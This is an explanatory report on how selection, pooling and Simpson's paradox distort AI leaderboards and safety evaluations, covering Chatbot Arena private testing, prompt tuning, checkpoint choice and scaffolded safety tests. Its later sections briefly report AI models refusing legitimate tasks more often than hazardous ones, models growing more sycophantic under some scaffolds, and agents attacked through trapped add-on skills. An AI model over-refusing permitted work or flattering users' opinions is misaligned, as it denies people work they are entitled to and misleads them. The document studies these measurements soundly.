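Xu and colleagues call their package of corrected scores, rank ranges and tiers RULER. It accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for variation between repeated runs or for what happened before an entry reached the leaderboard. If a team tried thirty configurations and submitted the best, RULER treats the result as a single entry.

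### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about hidden attempts concerns Chatbot Arena. Its operators turn users' votes between pairs of answers into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from about two million of these contests. They found that companies could test unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and publish only the best. Among the models tested between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, before Llama 4's release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

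They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, Aya-Vision-8B, to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a gap of this size is unremarkable. But a company that published only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck.

The gain from 27 attempts is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena, as the operator is now called, replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

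A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical variants. With evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a rating is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 27 identical variants would then be inflated by about 22 points after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000, so luck alone cannot plausibly produce a gain of 100.

The larger simulated gains depend on variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and users do benefit from a real difference if the company releases the winning variant. But the ranking compares the best of one company's 27 attempts with another company's only attempt, so a company whose models are weaker on average can rank higher because it had more tries.

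The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena says that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as it had room for. The 2024 policy from LMSYS (2024), which started the leaderboard, limited the public ranking to models that other people could use. A later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, explicitly allows all providers to test several variants before release. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on it.

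In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes are a good remedy because they played no part in selecting the model. If a model was selected on 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, pooling all 4,000 halves the inflation, and using only the new ones removes it. The threshold of ten was less convincing, since the score of the best of ten identical variants is already inflated about three-quarters as much as that of the best of 27.

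Arena had dropped that threshold by April 2026. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model that began with anonymous testing is preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. A company that offers early access to a model on the site must also confirm in writing that it will release that same model. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules. Companies may still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw the lower-scoring ones. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be released.

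### Tuned prompts

Selection also happens inside a single company or research group, often automatically. A prompt tuner is a program that generates many prompts, tries them on sample questions and keeps the ones that score best. If the developer reports the top prompt's score on the questions used to choose it, that score tends to be too high, because the prompt may have won partly by luck on those questions.

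Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested this with eleven open-weight models, two tuners and four tuning budgets. For each model and budget, they kept a shortlist of prompts and scored them on questions that the tuner had not used. They then compared several ways of reporting the result, including their own method, SIREN. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist, and split the new questions into two halves.
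2. Score every prompt on the first half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
3. Compute the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

The winning prompt's score overstated performance by 3.06 points on average when a random-search tuner was used on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. Using that score to judge whether the tuned prompts beat the default one gave the right answer in only 21 of 44 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. SIREN was off by 0.01 points on average and gave the right answer in 42 cases.

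The paper measures these errors against its own soft-selection reference, which is the expected result of using the shortlisted prompts in SIREN's proportions. This favors SIREN over the other methods. The reference is also close to the plain average of the shortlist, because a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%. Most developers would instead deploy the best prompt, which may really be better than that average.

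The other results suggest that much of the 3.06 points comes from this difference. Zhang and colleagues also chose the top prompt on one half of the questions and reported its score on the other half, which removes the winner's curse. The score was still above the reference, by 1.48 points with one split and by 2.25 when averaged over ten splits, so luck would account for about 0.8 to 1.6 of the 3.06 points.

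The choice of reference can change the verdict. With the second tuner, DSPy, and the second-smallest budget, the default prompt for the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% and the winning prompt scored 21.4%. The reference was 19.3%, below the default, so the paper counts the winner's report as a wrong verdict. But the prompts chosen on one half of the questions averaged 21.1% on the other half over ten splits, which also favours tuning. A developer who plans to deploy the top prompt could reasonably prefer it to the default.

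The overstatement varied with the tuner and the subject. It was 1.43 points with DSPy in mathematics, where the verdict from the winner's report was correct in 33 of 44 cases. On law questions, it was 1.90 points with random search and 1.01 with DSPy.

Softer weights can make margins of error more reliable. When two prompts are nearly tied, a tiny change in the data can switch the winner, which makes the margin of error hard to compute accurately. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for soft weights.

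### The best of several prompts

Some testers skip the search, run a few fixed prompts on each test, and report the highest score. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared this maximum with the mean while studying how best to track small models during training. The maximum appeared to separate models from random guessing more clearly than the mean in 80% of the 672 comparisons.

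Part of that advantage comes from picking the highest score. Because of noise, the highest of several scores is above their mean even when all the prompts are equally good, and even for an untrained model. At the first checkpoint, after very little training, the maximum was already 3.0 points above the mean, and by the end of training it was 5.3 points above.

The comparison with guessing was also uneven, because it compared the best score from several prompts with the chance level for one. Suppose a model guesses at random on 500 questions with four options each. Its expected score is 25% with one prompt, but if five prompts lead to independent guesses, its expected best score is about 27%. A fair baseline for the best of five prompts is therefore a guesser's expected best score over five prompts.

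This method picks the best prompt separately for each test, so it can also produce a row of scores that no single prompt achieved. Qian and colleagues still recommend running several prompts. They found that the mean and the maximum worked about equally well overall, though the mean rose more steadily as training went on.

### Checkpoints

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and developers often keep the one with the best test score. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examines 75 runs of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. Each run had between 10 and 31 checkpoints. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 points more accurate than the worst, which seems like a good reason to choose carefully.

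The test questions were split in half, and the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half was compared with the last checkpoint. The selected checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points higher on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34). Almost all of the apparent gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions.

Choosing the checkpoint with a separate set of about 300 questions did not clearly help either. On mathematics tests, the gain over the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss, a common measure of how well the model predicts the reference answers, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

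Selection had some value, since choosing with about 300 questions gave a checkpoint 0.32 points more accurate than choosing with 32. However, Chang and colleagues could not show that it beat the simplest rule. Their runs were mostly short and on mathematics, and selection could help more when training is longer or less stable.

### Selecting on one set and scoring on another

The standard remedy for the winner's curse, which Chang and colleagues used as a check, is to choose the configuration on one set of tasks and score it on another. The choice is made before the second set is scored, so the winner's luck on the first set doesn't affect its score on the second. On average, its score on the new tasks equals its true score, however many configurations the tester tried.

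In the example of twenty equal configurations, the winner would score about 54% on the first 500 tasks and, on average, 50% on another 500. Its chance of passing the 53% bar falls from nearly nine in ten to about one in ten, the same as for a configuration chosen at random.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, documents a full example of this procedure. The project tried to improve a small coding agent for a competition. In each of three rounds, it ran a few variants and the unchanged agent twice on each of 48 tasks, then selected the top scorer to run on new tasks. Before that second run, it set criteria for success, including a gain of at least 3.45 points and a p-value (the chance of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect) of at most 0.025.

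| Round | Variants tried | Lead when selected | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| 3 | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

None of the three passed. The third gained enough, but its p-value of 0.04 was too high. Nguyen calculates that the best of five variants identical to the original agent would lead it by 2.4 points on average, and that a lead of 6.2 or more would occur about 9% of the time. All five variants beat the original in the first round, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all compared with the same score for the original, which happened to be its lowest of the three rounds.

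The third variant kept most of its lead on new tasks, so a variant that wins by luck may also be better. A failed confirmation test does not prove that a variant is no better. Nguyen estimated beforehand, for example, that the third test would detect a true gain of the required size only about half the time.

Using separate tasks for choosing and scoring makes the choice less reliable and the final score less precise. If a tester splits 500 tasks evenly, the standard error of each score rises from 2.2 to 3.2 points. Repeating the split and averaging the scores makes better use of the tasks, but the tester may choose different configurations on different splits. The average then describes the procedure for choosing a configuration, and the configuration the tester finally deploys may do better or worse than that average.

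A scoring set also becomes less independent of the selection when it is reused. If a tester scores a winner, dislikes the result, changes the configuration and scores it again on the same tasks, those tasks have become part of the selection. Nguyen's third round reused the second round's 128 tasks to score a candidate that the project had designed after seeing the second round's result. Nguyen disclosed this before the run and concluded that any further test of that candidate would need tasks that no experiment had used.

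Running the winner again on the original tasks is easier but only partly solves the problem. New runs remove the luck of individual attempts, such as a coding agent finding the right file by chance, but a configuration that won because it happened to suit those 500 tasks will suit them again.

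## Unequal weights and Simpson's paradox

A tester can pick the wrong winner even when counting every run. If two models run under different mixes of configurations, the model that is worse under every configuration can still get the higher pooled score.

### Two models and two scaffolds

In this invented example, models A and B each attempt 100 equally hard tasks. The tester runs A mostly in a strong scaffold and B mostly in a weak one.

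| Model | Strong scaffold | Weak scaffold | All runs pooled | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 (74%) | 50% |
| B | 9 of 10 (90%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 60% |

B leads A by ten points under both scaffolds, but A leads by 38 points in the pooled results. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. The last column weights both scaffolds equally by averaging each model's two percentages, and B is ahead again.

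A pooled score is an average of the scores under each scaffold, weighted by the number of runs:

A: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74

B: 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 30 = 36.

The strong scaffold adds 60 points to either model's score. A used it for 90% of its runs and B for 10%, which raises A's pooled score by 0.8 × 60 = 48 points relative to B's. Subtracting the 10 points by which B leads on each scaffold leaves A's pooled lead of 38. A milder imbalance would also reverse the result. If A used the strong scaffold for 60% of its runs and B for 40%, A would score 56% and B 54%.

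A significance test would not reveal the problem. A's pooled lead is nearly six standard errors, while B's lead under the strong scaffold depends on ten runs and could easily be luck. If every count were 100 times larger, B's lead under each scaffold would be clearly significant, but A would still be 38 points ahead in the pooled results.

Public leaderboards can produce such imbalances because each team chooses its own scaffold. For instance, averaging all of a model's entries on SWE-bench Verified would weight each scaffold by the number of teams that submitted it.

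### Why shared weights prevent a reversal

Suppose there are m scaffolds. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the scores of A and B under scaffold j, and suppose both models have the same share wⱼ of their runs there. Then

pooled B − pooled A = w₁(b₁ − a₁) + w₂(b₂ − a₂) + … + wₘ(bₘ − aₘ).

If B is ahead under every scaffold, every bracket is positive. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. The sum is therefore positive, so B is ahead in the pooled results.

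The proof requires A and B to divide their runs between the scaffolds in the same proportions, but A could have 1,000 runs and B only 100. The simplest way to match the proportions is to run both models on every task under every scaffold.

Two other conditions rule out a reversal. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, prove that it cannot happen with two subgroups if either model has the same success rate in both. A reversal is also impossible if one model's worst score under any scaffold is above the other model's best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). In the example, A's 80% in the strong scaffold is above B's 30% in the weak one, so this second condition does not rule out a reversal.

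With shared weights, a model that leads under every scaffold also leads overall, but the size of its lead may not be preserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this exception for odds, the number of successes divided by the number of failures. B's odds are 2.25 times A's in the strong scaffold and 1.71 times in the weak one. With equal weights, B succeeds 60% of the time overall and A 50%, so B's overall odds are only 1.5 times A's, lower than under either scaffold. Chatbot Arena's ratings use a scale based on odds, so pooling can make two models look closer than they are in any group of voters.

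### From Yule to Berkeley

Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described associations that appear in subgroups but not in the totals, or vice versa. The effect is named after Edward Simpson for his 1951 paper. In his medical example, 61% of treated men recovered against 57% of untreated men, and 44% of treated women against 40% of untreated women. Overall, exactly half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel had published an example of a full reversal in 1934, and Colin Blyth first called the effect a paradox in 1972.

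Some writers define Simpson's paradox more strictly than others. For two subgroups and their total, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list 27 possible patterns, since each of the three comparisons can favour one side, the other or neither. Their definition covers only the four patterns in which both subgroups favour the same side and the total favours the other side or shows a tie. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, apply the name to any case where the conclusion changes with how finely one divides the groups.

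The most famous example fits only the looser definition. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of men and 30% of women. Women had the higher admission rate in four of these departments, and men in the other two. About half the men applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women.

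To correct for this, Freedman and colleagues weighted each department by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes. The weighted admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. But if each department is weighted by its number of female applicants instead, both rates are about 30%. The women's lead under the first weighting came largely from one department, which admitted 82% of its female applicants but had only 108 of them.

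The difference between the strict and loose definitions matters when choosing shared weights. In a true reversal, any shared weights give the same winner, so using them largely settles the comparison. When the subgroups disagree, the winner can depend on which shared weights are used.

True reversals occur in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites simulations in which a random table shows a reversal at most about 3% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to leaderboards, where strong teams may systematically pair certain models with better scaffolds.

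### When the pooled result is the right one

The same numbers can justify the opposite conclusion. Suppose A and B both attempt the same 100 tasks in one scaffold, and each model decides whether to write a plan before starting. A writes a plan for 90 tasks and solves 72 of them, plus 2 of the other 10. B writes a plan for 10 tasks and solves 9 of them, plus 27 of the other 90.

B is again ahead in both groups, but a user gets 74 tasks done with A and 36 with B. The pooled score is the right one here because whether to plan is part of how each model behaves, so splitting the results by planning removes a real advantage of A.

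The two cases have identical tables, so statistics alone cannot distinguish them. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) argues that distinguishing them requires knowing what causes what. He proves that an action that makes success more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes.

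In the scaffold example, replacing A with B does not change which scaffold a user has, so the theorem applies and B is the better choice. In the planning example, replacing A with B cuts the share of planned tasks from 90% to 10%, so the theorem's condition fails and B can do worse overall despite doing better in both groups.

Splitting by a variable that the model cannot affect is not always correct. Pearl shows that for some causal structures the pooled result is correct even though the treatment has no effect on the grouping, and that for others neither the pooled nor the split result is correct. Splitting by more variables is not always safer, because each split can reverse the comparison. In one of his illustrations, students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income.

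Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay disagree with Pearl that only causal reasoning can resolve the paradox, since their conditions for a reversal are purely arithmetic. They also argue that the pooled and split results can both be meaningful for the same data in the same context, depending on the question. Their objection is mostly about why people find the reversal surprising. Either side would give a tester similar practical advice, which is to establish what the user wants to know before choosing between the pooled and split results.

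Testers also have an advantage over people who study admissions or epidemics, because they can decide which model runs in which scaffold. If they run every combination, no model can score higher just because it was run more often in the better scaffolds. Testers most need causal reasoning when they use results that other people have already collected, such as public leaderboard entries.

### Reversals on identical tasks

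Running both models on the same tasks prevents a reversal if the score is a plain success rate. It does not always do so for other metrics. An important one is F1, which testers use when a model has to find rare items, such as harmful messages in a large collection. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful items that the model flags:

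F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all harmful items).

Suppose two models check the same 2,000 messages, in two sets of 1,000. Each set contains 100 harmful messages.

| Model | First set | F1 | Second set | F1 | F1 on all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 flags correct | 0.80 | 10 of 10 flags correct | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| B | 70 of 70 flags correct | 0.82 | 100 of 900 flags correct | 0.20 | 0.29 |

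B has the higher F1 on each set, but A's F1 over the whole collection is twice as high. Both models checked the same messages, but their weights differ because the overall F1 weights each set by the denominator of its F1 score, which includes the number of flags the model raised. B raised 900 flags in the second set, so that set, where it scored poorly, gets 85% of the weight in its overall F1, compared with 35% in A's.

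Neither way of computing F1 is wrong in itself. Someone who has to review every flagged message would probably prefer A, because B raised 800 false alarms, but someone who needs to catch as many harmful messages as possible might prefer B, which found 170 of the 200 while A found 90. The whole-collection score and the average of the parts are different measures, and a results page should state which one it shows.

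*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies how a language model's score on a whole dataset can differ from the average of its scores on the parts. The paper shows that accuracy avoids this problem because every item adds exactly 1 to the denominator. The two results can differ for precision, recall, F1 and BLEU, which scores translations by their overlap with a reference.

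The two kinds of score often moved in opposite directions between successive steps of training. In a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same, the F1-type score over the whole dataset and the average over single examples did so in 59 of 115 steps. A developer using the average to tell whether the whole-dataset score was improving would have done no better there than a coin toss. For translation, the two versions of BLEU moved in opposite directions at 77 of 195 sampled points.

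These figures can include cases where the parts moved in different directions, so they are not counts of true reversals. Yuan and colleagues prove that averaging F1 over single examples ranks models in the same order as accuracy. The experiment therefore in effect compares F1 with accuracy, and the two can easily diverge when one answer is much more common than the other, which explains the F1 result.

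### Who votes on Chatbot Arena, and about what

Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes on whatever its visitors choose to ask, so the mix of visitors and questions weights the ranking. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those. Another 205 asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular trick question for language models.

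The models' ranking changed with the topic. Jung and colleagues compared the order of the models within each topic with the overall order, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two are identical. The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

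These results show differences between subgroups, not Simpson's paradox. The paradox would require one model to score higher than another on every topic but lower overall, and Jung and colleagues report no such pair.

Direct comparisons on Arena cannot produce Simpson's paradox. Each vote compares two models on the same prompt, so both models have the same mix of topics and languages in the votes between them. By the proof above, a model that beats its rival in every language must also beat it in the pooled votes.

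Ratings are more vulnerable to Simpson's paradox because they also use indirect comparisons. Suppose models A and B are never compared directly, but both are compared with a third model, C. They beat C at the rates in the scaffold table, with mathematics replacing the strong scaffold and coding replacing the weak one. If A's votes are mostly about mathematics and B's are mostly about coding, A gets the higher rating even though B beats C more often on both subjects.

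Such a large imbalance is unlikely while both models are on the site, because Arena does not choose its pairs according to who is voting. The mixes could differ if models join and leave at different times. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that, besides private testing, Singh and colleagues found that Arena showed closed models more often and removed fewer of them. This makes unequal mixes more plausible, but it is not evidence of a reversal.

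### Do voters in different languages disagree?

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that Arena's overall ranking combines votes from groups with conflicting preferences. They analysed about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for single language families. Grok-4, one of the five, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

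Part of their evidence is that most votes cancel out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. They put the share at nearly two-thirds in their summary and at 72% in the main text. But votes cancel even without conflicting groups. If every voter has the same 64% chance of preferring the better model, the 36% of votes for the other model cancel an equal number for the better one, so 72% of all votes cancel.

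The comparison between languages is better evidence, though small samples weaken it. Rankings fitted to one language spread the models' scores much further apart than the overall ranking did, which Moondra and colleagues take as a sign that speakers of one language agree with each other. But they included groups with as few as 50 votes. With 52 models there are 1,326 pairs, so 50 votes leave at least 96% of them without a direct comparison. In creative writing in Italian, for example, the fitted ranking orders four models, although voters directly compared only two pairs of them.

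A ranking based on so few votes can spread widely by chance. Moondra and colleagues found a smaller spread in random groups of votes, which supports their explanation if those groups were as small as the language groups. They also scored each group's ranking on the votes used to fit it, which favours small groups. A fairer test would fit the ranking on half of a group's votes and use it to predict the other half.

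The proposed solution is to publish several rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it predicts the winner with enough confidence. The overall ranking covers 21% of the votes, while a set of five covers over 96%. The 96% is a union score, because it counts a vote as covered if any of the five rankings covers it. Two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps between the models could cover every vote, so the 96% does not show that voters fall into five groups or that a user could tell which ranking to follow.

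Moondra and colleagues mention Simpson's paradox as a related phenomenon. Like Jung and colleagues, they report differences between subgroups, but they do not identify a model that outperforms another in every language and trails it overall.

### A minority that the votes cannot reveal

A pooled ranking can fail a large group of users even when it correctly reflects every majority preference. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* with six models, a to f, and two populations of users. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models alphabetically and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with varied tastes, arranged so that every pair of models gets the same 60–40 split as in the first.

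Arena's method uses only votes between pairs of models, so it produces the same ranking for both populations, from a down to f. Suppose each user tries the top three models. Everyone in the second population finds their favourite among them, but 40% of users in the first find only the three models they like least, and their favourite is ranked last.

The two groups in the first population disagree about every pair, and the pooled ranking follows the larger group, so this is not Simpson's paradox either. Reweighting the votes would not reveal the minority unless the leaderboard also recorded who cast them or collected several comparisons from each user.

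Haghtalab and colleagues propose the second option. Their standard is that, for any k, at most 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside the top k to all the models in it. The top three in the first population violate this, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. Their method is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the standard. In experiments with data derived from Arena, it did better than that guarantee, while the usual ranking sometimes violated the standard.

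### Do the weights match real use?

One defence of pooled scores is that the weights reflect actual use. If 90% of users have the strong scaffold, a score that gives it 90% of the weight describes the average user better than a score with equal weights.

The defence works for a single model's score. In the scaffold example, A's 74% is what these users would get from A. The same users would get 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84% from B, not 36%. Real use can justify a set of weights only if the same set applies to both models. Because B is ahead under both scaffolds, A is not the better choice for any realistic mix of users.

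The defence is stronger when the subgroups disagree, and the mix can then affect which model ranks first. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes on programming and 45% of votes on everything else. If programming makes up 30% of the votes, as it does in Arena, X wins 49.5% overall and comes second. If programming made up more than a third of the votes, X would come first.

Arena's mix of prompts accurately reflects what its own visitors asked during those months. Whether it reflects how other people use the models is less clear, and questions about the letters in "strawberry" suggest that some visitors were testing the models instead of using them. A company building a tutoring service would have little reason to give programming 30% of the weight when choosing a model.

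Frequency is also only one measure of importance. A hospital may care more about a rare emergency than about a hundred routine letters, and a rare configuration can account for most of the harm covered by a pooled safety rate.

Giving every benchmark the same weight does not avoid these choices, because a benchmark with widely spread scores has more influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, demonstrate this by replacing some of a benchmark's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their expected order on that benchmark. Suppose X leads Y by ten points on one benchmark and trails by six on another, for an average lead of two. Replacing half of the first benchmark's answer key with random answers cuts X's lead there to about five points, which puts Y ahead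 on average.

Counting how often each model beats the others, instead of averaging scores, removes the effect of scale but can make the ranking of two models depend on which other models are included. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, two of three models are tied until adding a fourth puts one of them ahead, although the order of the original three stays the same on every task. Across 18 benchmarks, they found that the more the models' order varied from task to task, the more easily such irrelevant changes altered the final ranking.

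Jung and colleagues suggest letting users set the weights. They built an interface in which a user selects topics, decides how much each counts and sees the models' ranking change. This suits a buyer who knows what they will use the model for, but narrow topics have few votes. If a topic has 200 votes spread evenly over 53 models, each model appears in about eight of them, so its place in the ranking is mostly due to chance.

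## Pooled safety results that hide failing configurations

Running every configuration on the same tasks prevents the reversals of Simpson's paradox, but a pooled rate can still meet a set of safety requirements that no single configuration meets.

### Five configurations with one weakness each

Suppose a company tests five configurations of a model on harmful requests in five categories, with the same number of requests for each configuration in each category. It allows at most 10% harmful answers per category. Each configuration gives harmful answers 30% of the time in one category and 2% in the others, and no two configurations have the same weak category.

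| Configuration | Cat. 1 | Cat. 2 | Cat. 3 | Cat. 4 | Cat. 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7.6% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7.6% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 30% | 2% | 2% | 7.6% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| E | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Pooled | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The pooled rate in each category is (30 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/5 = 7.6%, so the pooled results pass in every category. Yet each configuration fails in one category, where its rate is three times the permitted rate. Averaging each configuration's rates across the categories also hides this failure, because every configuration averages 7.6%.

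The average passes because each configuration fails a different limit, as with safety and usefulness measured on different configurations. But if the company deploys configuration A, 30% of the answers in category 1 will be harmful.

Adding safe configurations to the pool makes a bad one harder to see. If one of n configurations has a harmful rate of h in some category and the others have a rate of r, the pooled rate is

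(h + (n − 1)r) / n.

If a pool gives equal weight to n configurations, and one fails at rate h while the others fail at rate r, the pooled failure rate is (h + (n − 1)r)/n. This stays within a limit b as long as h is at most nb − (n − 1)r. With a limit of 10% and the other configurations at 2%, the worst configuration can fail up to 42% of the time in a pool of five and 82% in a pool of ten.

### Pooled rates in published tests

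Some published safety results are pooled in this way. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), which tests whether agents stay safe when the add-on skills they use contain traps, reports overall rates across nine combinations of model and scaffold. Each combination contributes 108 of the 972 cases behind the attack success rate, so the overall rate is a plain mean of the nine rates. A configuration that failed a third of its cases would add less than four percentage points to it. The paper also breaks down task success by model and scaffold, so readers can check for differences that the overall task success rate may hide.

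A single refusal rate can hide large differences between configurations. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 46 fictional requests that concealed a biological hazard and 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research. The combinations refused between 1% and 62% of the hazardous requests and between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks. Nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous requests.

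Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which can block a request before the model has worked on it. For GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of legitimate tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. The same model with a different filter could therefore have a very different refusal rate, and an average over the 16 combinations would be a poor guide to any of them.

Equal scores can also hide different kinds of failure. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industrial settings, gives the example of two configurations with the same aggregate score. One is badly calibrated when its evidence is poor, while the other often picks an action that is acceptable but less useful. An operator with unreliable sensors would want to avoid the first.

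### Six models in four setups

The most detailed evidence on what pooling hides comes from a study of scaffolds, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks and analysed 60,112 responses. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, and lists the later departures from the plan, such as adding the sixth model.

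The benchmarks measure social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusal of the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench, counted as one) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each model answered the questions in four configurations:

- Direct use, with a single call to the model.
- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools.
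- Multi-agent, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer and the first may revise it.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

Gringras treated a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if the 90% interval for the change in the rate of safe responses lay entirely between −2 and +2 percentage points. This is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference, which can just mean that the test was too small. In the pooled results, the multi-agent scaffold lowered the rate by 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.37 to −0.28, so it counted as equivalent, as did ReAct. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe response in every 14.

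The results for individual models look quite different. The table gives the change from direct use in points, where positive numbers mean safer. The multi-agent column covers the multiple-choice questions, which make up three of the four benchmarks.

| Model | Multi-agent, multiple choice | Map-reduce, sycophancy resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.0 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | +3.3 |
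| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.7 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −4.8 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | +4.5 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0 | no valid data |
| Pooled | −0.8 (all four benchmarks) | +0.4 |

If a company relied on the pooled verdict and put GPT-5.2 or Mistral Large 2 into the multi-agent scaffold, the model's score on these questions would fall by more than twice the permitted margin. The pooled change is small because Llama 4's score rose by about as much as theirs fell.

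An equivalence test is especially vulnerable to this kind of cancelling because it limits both losses and gains. If one model falls by ten points and another rises by ten, the mean change is zero, although both models are far outside the margin. The sycophancy results under map-reduce came close to this. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The pooled rate changed only from 33.8% to 34.2%.

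Gringras looked for an explanation in the models' sub-questions. Opus 4.6 carried the user's politics, values or opinions into about half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama 4 into about a quarter. Both models resisted the user's opinion less often when they did this, but that is only an association, which Gringras found after the main analysis.

### Cancelling across benchmarks

Gains on some benchmarks also offset losses on others. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and the refusal score by 0.5, but raised TruthfulQA by 4.1 and sycophancy resistance by 2.1. Only the refusal result met the equivalence standard on its own.

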